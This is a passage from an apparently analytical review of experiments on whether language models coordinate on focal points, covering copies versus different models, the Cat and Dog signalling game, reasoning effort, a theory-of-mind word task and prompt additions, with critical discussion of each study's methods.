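Models also tended to choose typical examples in the informal test, in which five models answered 75 short prompts. When asked for a European capital, they tended to say Paris. When asked for a minor lake, all five said "pond", a common word for a small lake rather than the name of one. They disagreed more often than the experimenter expected when asked for an island or a moon, perhaps because several examples are about equally famous.

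Places raise the same difficulty. The codebook's example of Schelling salience is going to the Eiffel Tower to meet someone in Paris. That choice is easy because the tower is far more famous than any other landmark in the city. On the question about cities, models choosing by size would have answered Tokyo, so those that answered Paris were probably following some other cue.

### Search and rescue

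Aharon and colleagues applied the idea of focal points to finding lost hikers, using records of 65 real incidents. For each incident, a model received a terrain map centred on the place where the search began, with features such as trails, roads, streams and lakes, and had to predict a single point where searchers would find the person. The score was the distance between this point and the actual location.

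They compared a plain prompt with four prompts that directed the model towards human movement and notable features of the terrain. Over all 65 incidents, the best of the four reduced the average error by only 11 metres. It did better on the incidents that a model had classified as focal, meaning that searchers had found the hiker near a feature such as a trail junction, a stream crossing or a shoreline:

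| Incidents classified as focal by | Number | Average error, plain prompt | Average error, best focal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 36 | 2,580 m | 2,410 m |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 19 | 3,086 m | 2,882 m |

The focal prompts usually made predictions worse on the remaining incidents. Statistical tests suggest that the gains on focal incidents were not just noise, but they are less impressive than they look because the classifying models decided whether an incident was focal after seeing where the hiker had been found. Telling a model to look near landmarks should help in cases chosen because the hiker was near one. A rescue team does not know in advance which kind of case it has. The average error was also large, at more than two kilometres.

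The maps also contained a hint that real searchers would not have. Aharon and colleagues chose each map's width, from 8 to 20 kilometres, so that the hiker's location would fall inside the frame. A wider map therefore suggested that the hiker had gone further. Both kinds of prompt included this hint, so it does not explain the difference between them, but it makes the predictions better than they would be in a real search.

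The task has only one player, so it is not a matching game. The hiker's location was fixed before the model answered and did not depend on any guess about what a searcher would do. The hiker may have followed a stream because it was easy to walk along, or stopped because of an injury. A model that predicts the location well has learned how lost people move. At most, the task resembles the guess version of a question.

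The problem would be a coordination game only if the hiker knew that a search was under way and went where the searchers were likely to look, while the searchers tried to work out where that was. It would then be a wilderness version of Schelling's problem of two strangers meeting in New York. The records of the 65 incidents give the start and end points, but not whether any of the hikers reasoned this way.

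## Copies of one model and pairs of different models

A cue helps two players match only if both follow it. Two copies of one model are more likely to follow the same cue than two models from different companies, and Ballestero and colleagues measured the difference on their 12 open questions. Their 16 models form 120 pairs of different models. Each model answered each question 50 times, so every pair yields 2,500 combinations of answers per question.

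| Agreement rate | Two runs of one model | Two different models | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking freely | 58% | 37% | 14% |
| Rewarded for matching | 72% | 53% | 31% |

Copies of one model match more often than different models do, by 21 points when they pick freely and by 19 when matching is rewarded, so their lead hardly depends on whether they are trying to match. The reward raises the match rate by 16 points for different models, and by about as much for copies and for people. Two different models picking freely match more often than two people who can earn a dollar by matching.

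The fact that copies come out ahead is not a discovery, because arithmetic guarantees it. Suppose one model gives each possible answer with probability p and another gives it with probability q. Adding up over all the answers:

Σpq = ½(Σp² + Σq²) − ½Σ(p − q)²

The left side is the cross-model agreement rate, and Σp² and Σq² are the two self-agreement rates. The last term is never negative, so two models cannot match each other more often than the average of their self-agreement rates. The experiment shows how far below that average the cross-model rate falls. The rate was 53 per cent, and it would have been close to zero if the 16 models had had nothing in common.

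A model can still match a different model more often than it matches a copy of itself. For example, a model that answers "Paris" 60 per cent of the time and "Tokyo" 40 per cent matches its own copy 52 per cent of the time, but a partner that always answers "Paris" would match it 60 per cent of the time. An inconsistent model, such as the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a self-agreement of 0.39, may do better with a more consistent partner.

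### Pairs that already agree

Ballestero and colleagues also compared how often each pair matched when picking freely and when rewarded for matching. Almost every pair matched more often with the reward. Pairs that matched often when picking freely also tended to match often when rewarded, so a pair's free choices give some idea of how well it will coordinate.

The obvious explanation for the correlation is that many answers stay the same when the reward appears. For example, two models that both name Toyota by default will go on naming it. Consistency could also produce some of the correlation, because a model that nearly always gives the same answer will match any partner with the same most common answer, with or without a reward. Half the models ran at a temperature of 0.5, which makes answers more consistent. The plot doesn't show how much each explanation contributes. The 120 pairs also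 provide less evidence than 120 independent pairs would, because each model appears in 15 of them.

### Models from one family

Aharon and colleagues found that pooling answers only from models of the same family raised the normalised coordination index (NCI) substantially, and they attribute the rise to less varied output. Part of the rise comes from family pools having a larger share of answer pairs from two runs of the same model. That share is about one in seven when all seven models are pooled, one in three for the three Llama models, and one in two for either the two Qwen models or the two GPT-oss models. The family pools would therefore score higher even if the Llama models were no more similar to each other than to Qwen.

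A cleaner test would compare the agreement between Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 with the agreement between Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, leaving out pairs of copies of the same model. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much being from the same family matters. Aharon and colleagues point out that choosing a partner from the same family is often impossible anyway, because the other player's model may be unknown or controlled by someone else.

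In a much larger set of games, coordination rates did not differ systematically by developer. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, reports rates between 0.62 and 0.85 for 25 models from seven developers, though these models played repeated rounds and could see the earlier ones.

### Five models from five companies

The LessWrong test *Can LLMs Coordinate?* gave the 75 prompts to five different models. A model earned one point for each of the other four it matched, so it could earn at most 4 points on a prompt. GPT-5 came first with 138 points, or 1.84 matches per prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 123, or 1.64. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 each scored 128, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 127. Each model answered each prompt only once, so gaps this small could well be luck.

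Each match gives both models a point, so the 644 points come from 322 matches. Five models form 10 pairs, which makes 750 comparisons over the 75 prompts. The agreement rate is therefore 322 out of 750, or about 43 per cent.

This is 10 points below the 53 per cent for different models in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment. The LessWrong test rejects answers that differ by even a single word, which lowers its figure, but probably not by much. Each extra matching pair would raise the rate by 0.13 points, and the post and its comments mention only a few near misses. Harder prompts probably explain more of the gap, since the experimenter deliberately included vague ones.

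| Prompt | Answers | Matching pairs out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A number between 1 and 10 | 7 from all five models | 10 |
| A minor town in the USA | Springfield from four | 6 |
| An unusual phrase | "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" from four | 6 |
| The worst country | North Korea from four, "None" from Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6 |
| An animal | Dog or cat from four, llama from Grok 4 | 2 or 3 |
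| A rich man | Five different answers | 0 |

The models could all have chosen 7 without reasoning about their partner, because models usually choose 7 as a random number in that range. Matching on the unusual phrase is more impressive, because there are endless unusual phrases to choose from. The one they chose is the linguist Noam Chomsky's example of a sentence that is grammatical but meaningless. The choice of Springfield puzzled the experimenter, who knew it mainly from *The Simpsons*. Commenters replied that towns in many states share the name and that one of them is the capital of Illinois.

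The answers to "A rich man" included "A poor man", "If I were a Rich Man" and "camel through the eye of a needle". One commenter concluded that the models had not understood the task. The experimenter, who had read their written reasoning, disagreed and thought that models gave strange answers when they found no obvious focal point. The prompt is also harder because it doesn't name a category. For "A number between 1 and 10", the players only have to settle on a number, but for "A rich man" they must first settle on a kind of answer, such as the name of a billionaire, a continuation of the phrase or its opposite.

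Grok 4 answered "Grok" when the prompt was "An AI model". That might work well if all its partners were copies of Grok 4, but it is a poor choice when they are models from four other companies. A model's best answer can therefore depend on whether its partners are copies of itself or different models.

### The argument from identical reasoning

There is a tempting argument that a player whose partner is a copy cannot fail:

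1. The partner runs the same program on the same prompt.
2. The same program, given the same prompt, reaches the same answer.
3. Whatever one player chooses, the other therefore chooses too.
4. Every option is therefore a safe choice.

Ballestero and colleagues prove that if two users run the same deterministic algorithm with the same message, they get the highest possible payoff in a coordination game. The same reasoning would extend beyond matching games to many of the other games that Sinishaw and colleagues had copies play.

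The argument is weak because it doesn't identify which option to choose. If every option is equally safe, a player who accepts the argument may as well pick at random. Two copies that each pick at random from ten cities match 10 per cent of the time, so accepting step 4 can make step 2 false.

Step 2 holds at the lowest temperature, but the copies would match there even without the argument. It can fail at ordinary temperatures, because each copy samples its words separately and the two can reach different answers. Step 1 also fails if the two prompts differ, for instance because the players have different roles.

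A model that knows its partner is a copy could match it more often by always giving its own most common answer. For example, a model that names the same flower in only 60 per cent of runs would match its copy every time if both always named that flower. But the model has to know which answer it gives most often, and a single run doesn't show how often other runs would give the same answer.

### Telling a model who its partner is

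In Ballestero and colleagues' main experiment, the prompt described the partner as another language model. They repeated the matching task with two other descriptions: "another person", and another person using an identical copy of the model. They then estimated how much self-agreement changed, allowing for differences between models and between questions.

| Description of the partner | Change in self-agreement | Standard error |
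|---|---|---|
| A person using an identical copy | +1.7 points | 1.4 |
| Another person | +0.9 points | 1.1 |

Neither change is statistically significant, and the standard errors make an effect much larger than 5 points unlikely in either case. By comparison, the reward for matching raised self-agreement by 14 points.

The models wrote 18 per cent more sentences of reasoning when the partner was described as using a copy, so they did not simply overlook the information. Ballestero and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash label the assumption about the partner in each text. With the copy description, the most common labels were that the partner was a copy and that the text did not mention the partner's identity. This description is slightly odd, because a person using a copy might overrule its answer. A plainer description might have had a larger effect.

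The result for "another person" compares two runs of one model that both expect a human partner, so it doesn't measure how often a model would match an actual human. The answers from the main experiment suggest that the difference matters. When people tried to match each other on a letter of the alphabet, 73 per cent wrote "a", while the models split between "e" and "a". The published shares imply that two people would match about 54 per cent of the time, and a person and a model about 37 per cent. A model that adapted to a human partner would answer "a" more often, but self-agreement alone can't show whether that happened.

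In the persona test, each run answered as one of 50 human participants, which changed the player's identity instead of the partner's. Ballestero and colleagues ran it on 14 of the original 16 models because developers had withdrawn the other two. The matching prompt described the partner as another person but gave no details of their profile.

Across all pairs of models, personas made matching worse. A player's partner can't know that the player is, say, a 31-year-old teacher, so a player who wants to match should ignore the persona and choose something that everyone would think of. The models evidently let the persona affect some of their answers. Personas also give two copies of a model different prompts, which removes part of the advantage of being copies.

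### A game with different roles and a safe option

Copies of one model can't rely on having the same prompt in Cat and Dog, a game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. One player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog and can use a light to tell the other, Bob, which it is. She can also give up some reward to remove the wall between them, or end the game. The players share every reward, and both know all the rules.

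| What Alice does | What Bob does | Total for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the game | Nothing | 1 |
| Removes the wall (−5) | Sees the animal and names it (+10) | 5 |
| Uses the light as a signal | Guesses correctly | 10 |
| Uses the light as a signal | Guesses wrongly | −10 |
| Uses the light as a signal | Declines to guess | 0.5 |

In this game, the players' interests never conflict, and using the light poses the same problem as choosing a number. "On means cat" and "on means dog" work equally well, as long as both players use the same code. The game differs from pure coordination because the players don't name the same thing and a safe option is available.

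Suppose Alice signals, and Bob reads the light her way with probability q and the opposite way otherwise. The expected reward is:

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

Removing the wall guarantees 5, so the signal is better only if 20q − 10 is greater than 5, which requires q to be above 75 per cent. If Alice has no idea how Bob will read the light, q is 50 per cent and the signal is worth nothing on average. If Bob declines to guess, the pair gets 0.5, which is also much less than 5.

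Copies need a strong preference for one code to meet the requirement. Suppose a model takes "on" to mean cat in a share p of its runs, whether it plays Alice or Bob. Two copies then use the same code with probability p² + (1 − p)², which exceeds 75 per cent only if p is above about 0.85 (or below 0.15, if "on" usually means dog). A mild preference, such as two runs in three, isn't enough.

### Two opposite "natural" codes

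Hayler and colleagues told the models that their partners might be different models and instructed them to play in a way that would work well with such partners. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, but reasoned that an action usually goes with the first option, so "on" should mean cat. It also considered removing the wall, but chose the chance of 10 points over a certain 5.

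With the light on, GPT-5.2 guessed dog, reasoning that "light on = dog" was the natural convention because a light is an active warning. The pair lost 10 points. GPT-5.2 did not mention the option of declining to guess in its reasoning. Either justification sounds plausible when read alone. A model can find a reason for whichever code it has adopted and wrongly assume that its partner must share that reason.

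Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on means cat", so it could coordinate with its own copies. But this convention was arbitrary, and the model did badly with other models. The same pattern appears in the programs that models wrote in advance to play both roles. The first column of scores below is for pairs of programs that the same model wrote separately, and each of those scores comes from only three pairs.

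| Model | With another program by the same model | With programs by other models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| Average | 2.41 | −0.51 |

The two models that coordinated best with themselves did worst with the others. A firm habit helps when the partner shares it but hurts when the partner has the opposite one. Copies of the same model don't necessarily share a code, as the programs that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote separately mostly contradicted each other. Both averages are well below the 5 points that removing the wall would have secured.

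Newer models did somewhat better when they played the game directly, without writing a program. Hayler and colleagues tested Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in every combination, with five games for each. Copies averaged 4.5 points and different models 2.9, but with so few games the difference could be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned exactly 5 points in all 20 of its games as Alice, which is possible only by removing the wall. Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, tended to take the gamble instead. Hayler and colleagues' remedy is to give all players the same short set of written principles, which also leads models to remove the wall.

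### When the models knew they faced themselves

Hayler and colleagues then tested whether other models could benefit from a private habit as Gemini 3 Pro had. They told each model that its partner was an identical instance of the same model in a different role, and sampled its move 100 times from the same position.

Most of the changes were for the worse. As Alice, GPT-5.2 had removed the wall in about 75 per cent of runs. With the new statement, it did so in about 5 per cent and otherwise switched on the light, whichever animal it saw. A light that is always on gives Bob no information, so he can only guess, and the pair scores zero on average. When two smaller open models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, saw a dog, they had removed the wall more than 95 per cent of the time, but now did so only about 50 per cent of the time. As Bob, they also guessed more often where they had previously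 declined.

GPT-5.2 apparently treated its signal as one a copy would understand, without having a fixed signal to send. This may be because each run sees only one animal. A run that sees a cat can use "on" to mean cat, a run that sees a dog can use "on" to mean dog, and neither has access to the other's choice. Bob sees only the light, so he can't tell which meaning Alice chose, even though he is the same model.

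The same kind of information barely affected answers to Ballestero and colleagues' naming questions. There, the copies had identical prompts, and a model that relied too much on its copy gave up no safe option. In Cat and Dog, the copies were shown different things, and relying on the copy meant giving up a guaranteed 5 points.

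## Reasoning about the partner

Most models played Cat and Dog worse after learning that their partner was a copy of themselves. Perhaps they needed to reason for longer, which often helps models a lot on mathematics and other formal problems. The evidence that it also helps in matching games is patchy.

### More effort on the same questions

Some models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they write before answering. Aharon and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B on the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions at low, medium and high effort. Higher effort did not clearly raise either model's score on the normalised coordination index (NCI) in either city, and sometimes lowered it. Earlier work they cite suggests that people match better when they reason more about the task.

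Even when GPT-oss-120B reasoned at greater length, it often still chose an option by its position in the list. More reasoning was unlikely to correct this, because the prompt didn't mention that the lists were shuffled.

Aharon and colleagues also describe answers they regard as overthinking. When a prompt told GPT-oss-120B to answer as someone from Nottingham, at high reasoning effort it often chose the year 1978, because the football club Nottingham Forest won the league that year. Most people had guessed that a partner would say 2000, so this reasoning made a match less likely. The other example is less convincing, because although the model chose red from a list of colours for being the club's colour, red was also the most common answer when Mehta and colleagues asked people to match on a colour.

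More reasoning effort didn't help in the Bargaining Table game either. Two players each assign every disc on a board to one player or the other. If they agree, that player gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. With the plain prompt, GPT-oss averaged 28.2 points at low effort, 28.3 at medium and 29.0 at high, while the recorded human players it faced averaged 24.9, 26.8 and 24.6. Model size mattered much more, with the human side averaging 18.8 points against the 20-billion-parameter model and 32.0 against the 120-billion one.

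### Reasoning models and other models

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Ballestero and colleagues put 11 of their 16 models in this group and found that the two groups did about equally well when matching paid. These averages come from their published rates for each model:

| Self-agreement | Picking freely | Trying to match | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
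| Five other models | 0.66 | 0.72 | +0.07 |
| Eleven reasoning models | 0.55 | 0.72 | +0.17 |

The reasoning models gained more, but they also started lower, and models with weak defaults generally gained the most in this experiment. The grouping is also rough, since Gemma 3 27B counts as a reasoning model although it wrote only 129 sentences of reasoning in 600 attempts to match.

A fairer comparison pairs related models:

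| Other model | Reasoning model | Match rate, other model | Match rate, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Phi-4 Reasoning | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-70B | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o | o4-mini | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The reasoning model did better in four of the five pairs. In the last three pairs, it was also the newer model, which could explain the difference. The two Phi-4 models are closest to a controlled comparison, because they have the same size and temperature. Even there, counting unreadable replies as failed matches would lower Phi-4 Reasoning's rate to about 0.61 and erase its lead, if such replies were as common here as in the experiments overall. DeepSeek-70B, a version of Llama trained to reason, matched itself less often than Llama 3.3 did.

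Models that wrote more did not match their partners more often. The eight that wrote the most, at over 30 sentences per reply, averaged 0.69 when trying to match, and the eight that wrote the least averaged 0.76. This is weak evidence because the models differ in many other ways and some developers release only a summary of the reasoning.

### Mixed results in Cat and Dog

In the game Cat and Dog, Alice can either use a light to signal which animal she sees or remove a wall and secure 5 points for the pair. Hayler and colleagues report in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that more effort helped some models in this game and hurt others. The table shows the average score over 100 games between copies of the same model for two smaller models, and how often Alice removed the wall for three stronger ones. Removing the wall is the sensible choice when the players have no agreed code.

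| Model | Measure | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Average score | 3.23 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Average score | 1.20 | −0.75 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Removed the wall | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | Removed the wall | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Removed the wall | 6% | 6% | 11% |

Hayler and colleagues conclude that more reasoning effort lowered the scores of both smaller models. The drop for GPT-5 mini is probably real, but each Grok 4.1 Fast score has a standard error of about 1 point, so the differences between its scores could easily be due to chance. When these models thought for longer, they more often imagined a code that the partner must share.

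Claude Opus 5 showed the opposite trend. At low effort it always signalled with the light, and at high effort it removed the wall in about three out of four runs. Changing the effort level barely affected GPT-5.6 Sol, which removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2 did at every level.

The same study also contains some evidence that models play worse with no reasoning at all, even if more reasoning doesn't help every model. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think normally played close to the best strategy. When Hayler and colleagues turned off their reasoning and read the probability of each action directly from the model, both played markedly worse.

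### Why longer thinking might not help

On a mathematics problem, two copies of a model that think for longer should both move towards the one right solution. In a matching game, an option is good only if the partner also chooses it, and a longer search may turn up more candidates. Suppose that after brief thought a model names its favourite 80 per cent of the time and one alternative otherwise. Two copies match 68 per cent of the time. If longer thought turns up a third candidate and the shares become 50, 30 and 20 per cent, they match only 38 per cent of the time, even though each copy's argument for its choice may be better.

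Another explanation is that models use the extra text to justify an arbitrary choice, as Gemini 3 Pro did with the light. This would produce firm answers that conflict with the partner's, whereas a longer search would produce scattered ones. This explanation fits the smaller models in Cat and Dog better than GPT-oss on the lists, where the main problem was a rule that couldn't work.

Hayler and colleagues name two likely causes of failure in their game: weak reasoning about the partner, and not noticing that no shared code exists. They point out that their experiments don't separate the two.

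The naming games can't settle this, because players have almost no information about the partner to reason from. A better test would give each player specific information about the partner and vary only what the partner knows, so that the sensible answer changes.

### A tailor, a surgeon and four words

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) built a game of this kind, the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task ("epistemic" means "about what each player knows"), to measure theory of mind, the ability to predict and explain what others do by working out what they believe and want. In the usual test, the Sally-Anne story, Sally puts away a marble, Anne moves it while Sally is out, and a child has to say where Sally will look for it. Models' training text probably includes many versions of this story, so a correct answer may show only that a model recognises the pattern.

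In the new game, two copies of one model each play a person with a profession. They see the same four words in different random orders and win only if they choose the same word. In one scenario, a bespoke tailor and a general surgeon choose among these words:

- *fabric*, which goes with the tailor
- *scalpel*, which goes with the surgeon
- *stitches*, which goes with both, though less strongly
- *bicycle*, a common word that goes with neither

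The professions and the words stay the same in all three conditions. Only the statement about who knows what changes.

| Condition | What the tailor knows | What the surgeon knows | Expected word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both know | The partner is a surgeon | The partner is a tailor | *stitches* |
| One knows | The partner is a surgeon who doesn't know the tailor's profession | The partner knows the surgeon's profession | *scalpel* |
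| Neither knows | Nothing about the partner's profession | Nothing about the partner's profession | *bicycle* |

When both players know, *fabric* favours one and *scalpel* the other, and they have no way to tell whose word to use. Rocca and colleagues therefore expect them to choose *stitches*, which avoids having to pick between the two.

When only the tailor knows the partner's profession, the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, and so no reason to choose *fabric* or notice that *stitches* connects the two professions. The tailor should see this and choose the surgeon's word, *scalpel*. The surgeon knows that the partner knows the surgeon's profession, and so should choose *scalpel* too.

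When neither player knows the other's profession, the tailor's link to *fabric* and the surgeon's link to *scalpel* are private, so each should ignore their own profession and choose the word that doesn't depend on any profession.

These answers call for different kinds of reasoning. In cognitive hierarchy theory, players respond to a guess about a less reflective partner. If unreflective players name their own trade's word, this reasoning leads the tailor to say *scalpel* when only the tailor knows the other's trade. When both know, it fails because the tailor says *scalpel* and the surgeon says *fabric*. Players can reach *stitches* more easily through team reasoning, in which they look for the rule that would work best if both followed it. A model could be good at one kind of reasoning and poor at the other.

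### What the models did

Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models, 10 of them from Google. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only one the researchers clearly treat as a frontier model, the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and 12 open-weight models with 1 to 31 billion parameters. Each model played 90 games, covering 10 scenarios, three conditions and three prompts. One prompt asked only for the word, one asked for step-by-step thinking, and one asked the model to think about what the other player would do given what each knew.

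| Condition | Gemini 3.1 Pro, expected word | Most other models, expected word |
|---|---|---|
| Both know | Nearly 100% | Under half of games |
| One knows | Nearly 100% | About 20–30% |
| Neither knows | Struggled without the guiding prompt | Almost always failed without the guiding prompt, about 10–30% with it |

Random play is a weak baseline for the 20 to 30 per cent success rate on the expected word. Two players who choose at random among four words match 25 per cent of the time, but they match on one particular word only about 6 per cent of the time, so the observed rate is several times higher. However, the surgeon can reach *scalpel* simply by naming the surgeon's own tool. If the surgeon always does so, the pair succeeds exactly as often as the tailor chooses *scalpel*, and a success rate of 20 to 30 per cent would mean that the tailor chose it about as often as someone picking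 at random. This fits what Rocca and colleagues found, since most failures in this condition came from the knowing player choosing *fabric* or *stitches* (or their equivalents in other scenarios).

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are the best evidence so far that a model can reason about what its partner knows. The first two conditions use the same professions and the same four words, and the tailor's prompt differs only in whether the surgeon knows about the tailor. Gemini changed its answer from *stitches* to *scalpel*. A default answer based on the words or the profession would have been the same both times.

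Asking the other models for explicit reasoning tended to reduce matches on words other than the expected one and only sometimes increased matches on the expected word. Rocca and colleagues interpret this as reasoning breaking up accidental matches. But under the prompt, any match counted as a win, so a model that lost accidental matches without gaining others did worse. Only the most capable models succeeded more often with the extra reasoning.

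### Where the reasoning went wrong

Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged the written reasoning. For every game that ended without a match, it checked both players' texts for 11 kinds of error, grouped into errors about professions and word meanings, errors about who knows what, and errors of strategy.

When only one player knew the other's profession, models most often erred by misjudging or ignoring what their partner knew. They rarely made mistakes about their own knowledge. In one response, the tailor wrote, contrary to the prompt, that the surgeon knew the tailor's profession, and chose *fabric*.

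When neither knew, the most common error was what Rocca and colleagues call egocentric projection, in which a player chooses the word for its own profession as if it stood out to everybody. Players who did this often also made a mistake about who knew what. One tailor, for example, asserted that the other player was a tailor too.

When both knew, the models made fewer errors, and the errors were different. Some models made unintended associations between words and professions, and others invented goals such as being original. One model playing a tailor chose *fabric* because it expected the surgeon to think a step ahead and so rejected *scalpel* and *stitches* as too obvious. Avoiding the obvious words might make sense against an opponent, but here the partner wins only by matching.

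The judge also found many texts that described both players' knowledge correctly in games that still failed. Rocca and colleagues see this as a weakness in turning correct beliefs into choices. But some of these texts may contain no error, because one player's mistake makes the whole game fail. If the surgeon correctly chooses *scalpel* and the tailor chooses *fabric*, the surgeon's sound reasoning is still counted as part of a failed game.

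Also, the judge looked for these errors only in failed games, so we don't know how often the same mistakes appeared in successful ones. One category covers plausible associations that differ from those the designers intended, and a player who makes such an association hasn't necessarily reasoned badly.

### Is the expected word the right one?

Both players win if they choose the same word, whichever of the four it is, so the payoffs don't determine which word to expect. Rocca and colleagues decided in advance which word a rational player would choose. Their arguments are reasonable, especially for *scalpel*, but other choices are defensible too.

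*Bicycle* is the most obvious rival. *Stitches* goes with both *fabric* and *scalpel*, so *bicycle* is the odd one out whatever the players know about each other. One of the models' texts in the neither-knows condition gives this reason for choosing it. Two players who always took the odd one out could match in all three conditions without considering the partner's knowledge. Their answer would be scored as correct when neither knows and as an accident in the other two conditions. A player who knows nothing about the partner could also choose *stitches*, because it is linked to two of the other words.

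The shuffled order removes position as a cue but leaves alphabetical order. A pair that always chose the alphabetically first word would win all 90 games. Its word would be the expected one in 1 of the 10 scenarios when both know, 3 when one knows and 6 when neither knows. The 60 per cent when neither knows would be higher than the 10 to 30 per cent that most models reached with guidance.

Some of the other lists are less clear-cut than the tailor's, because a word other than the unrelated one could also attract a player looking for the odd one out. For a baker and a ceramic artist, the words are *flour*, *clay*, *knead* and *umbrella*, and the shared word, *knead*, is the only verb. For a botanist and a web developer, *JavaScript* is the only proper name.

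Gemini 3.1 Pro generated the scenarios, scored best on them and judged the reasoning. This may have given it an advantage, because the scenarios probably reflect its own sense of which words go with which profession. That advantage can't easily explain why Gemini changed its answer when the partner's knowledge changed. Rocca and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet validated the word associations or formally checked the judge against people or other models.

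Also, in the one-knows condition, the surgeon learns from the prompt that the partner knows the surgeon's profession, but not that the partner is aware of the surgeon's ignorance. If the tailor wrongly thought that the surgeon knew everything, *stitches* would be the natural choice, so the surgeon has to make an assumption about what the tailor believes.

Each model played each of the ten scenarios once under each combination of condition and prompt, which gives only 10 games per model for each combination. A result of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate between about 7 and 65 per cent. Two of the scenarios are also nearly the same, because both pair a tailor with a surgeon and differ mainly in the unrelated word. The pattern across the 14 models is more reliable than any one model's score, although the eight Gemma models are closely related.

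No people have played the game yet. Rocca and colleagues plan to test pairs of people and then people with models. Until then, we can't tell whether a low score means that the models are weak at the game or that the expected word isn't very focal. People might also find the neither-knows condition hard, since Gneezy and Rottenstreich's students often recognised the odd one out but didn't choose it. Giving players the same four words without any professions would also help, because it would show which word stands out when players don't have to consider what a partner knows.

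## Instructions that raise the match rate

Adding a few sentences of advice to the prompt is the easiest way to change how models play, because it requires no further training. In Ballestero and colleagues' naming games, telling models that their partner was a copy of themselves barely raised the match rate. Advice about how to choose is more likely to work than information about the partner, because it can push every player towards the same kind of answer.

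### Three added instructions

Aharon and colleagues tried three such additions, one at a time, on the pick, guess and coordinate tasks from Amsterdam and Nottingham:

- The distinctness prompt (their name for it is "saliency") recommends an option entirely different from the others, for example one from another category.
- The ranked-cue prompt ("all-features") defines uniqueness, uniqueness complement, centrality and extremeness. The model should choose the only option with one of these properties. If several options qualify, it should prefer a unique one, then an extreme one, then a central one, and a unique complement last.
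- The culture prompt places the model in Nottingham or Amsterdam and asks it to choose what a person from there would like to do or obtain. In the guess and coordinate tasks, the partner becomes a human from the same city instead of another language model.

The table shows scores on the normalised coordination index (NCI), where chance is about 1. The first number in each pair is for the three large Llama models and the second for the two large Qwen models.

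| City and task | People | Plain | Distinctness | Ranked cues | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 / 1.77 | 2.83 / 2.30 | 2.23 / 1.90 | 2.34 / 2.98 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 / 1.82 | 2.56 / 2.08 | 2.06 / 1.98 | 2.58 / 3.00 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 / 1.92 | 2.39 / 2.17 | 2.17 / 2.08 | 2.59 / 2.80 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 / 1.99 | 2.24 / 2.02 | 1.87 / 1.74 | 2.48 / 2.47 |
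| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 / 2.11 | 1.94 / 2.00 | 2.07 / 1.78 | 2.47 / 2.58 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 / 2.14 | 2.29 / 1.69 | 2.05 / 1.77 | 2.66 / 2.31 |

On the coordinate task, the culture prompt gave the best score for both families in both cities. The gain was large for Qwen in Amsterdam (0.88) but only 0.16 and 0.17 in Nottingham. The other two prompts lowered every coordinate score in Nottingham by 0.21 to 0.45.

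Aharon and colleagues report that the culture prompt markedly improved results in Nottingham, but they are referring to a chart that pools all seven models. If the pooled score rose much more than the scores within each family, the prompt probably helped mainly by bringing models from different families closer together. GPT-oss, which the table leaves out, may instead have gained much more than the other two.

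The added instructions mostly worked by giving the models a stronger default. With the plain prompt, scores rose by 0.15 to 0.29 when the task changed from picking to coordinating. None of the added instructions increased that rise by more than 0.03, and several turned it into a drop. With the culture prompt, for example, Qwen matched more often when it was choosing freely than when it was trying to match.

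The ranked-cue prompt's poor result isn't surprising, because the ranking specifies which cue comes first but not which property to look at. It also puts uniqueness complement last, although people in Amsterdam tended to use that cue when they coordinated.

Similar instructions had mixed results in the Bargaining Table game, where contested discs reduce both players' payoffs, so their combined payoff measures how well they matched. With the plain prompt, GPT-oss-20B and the recorded human players had a combined average of 47.3 points. Adding the four cues lowered this to 36.5, while advice to anticipate the other player's moves raised it to 50.7. GPT-oss-120B's combined totals stayed between 58.9 and 61.6 with all three prompts.

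### Answering as someone from Nottingham

The culture prompt worked best when everyday life in the city suggested one answer. On the question about times of the week, it led the models to choose Saturday night, and the NCI on the coordinate task was 4.74. With five options, that means two runs agreed about 95 per cent of the time.

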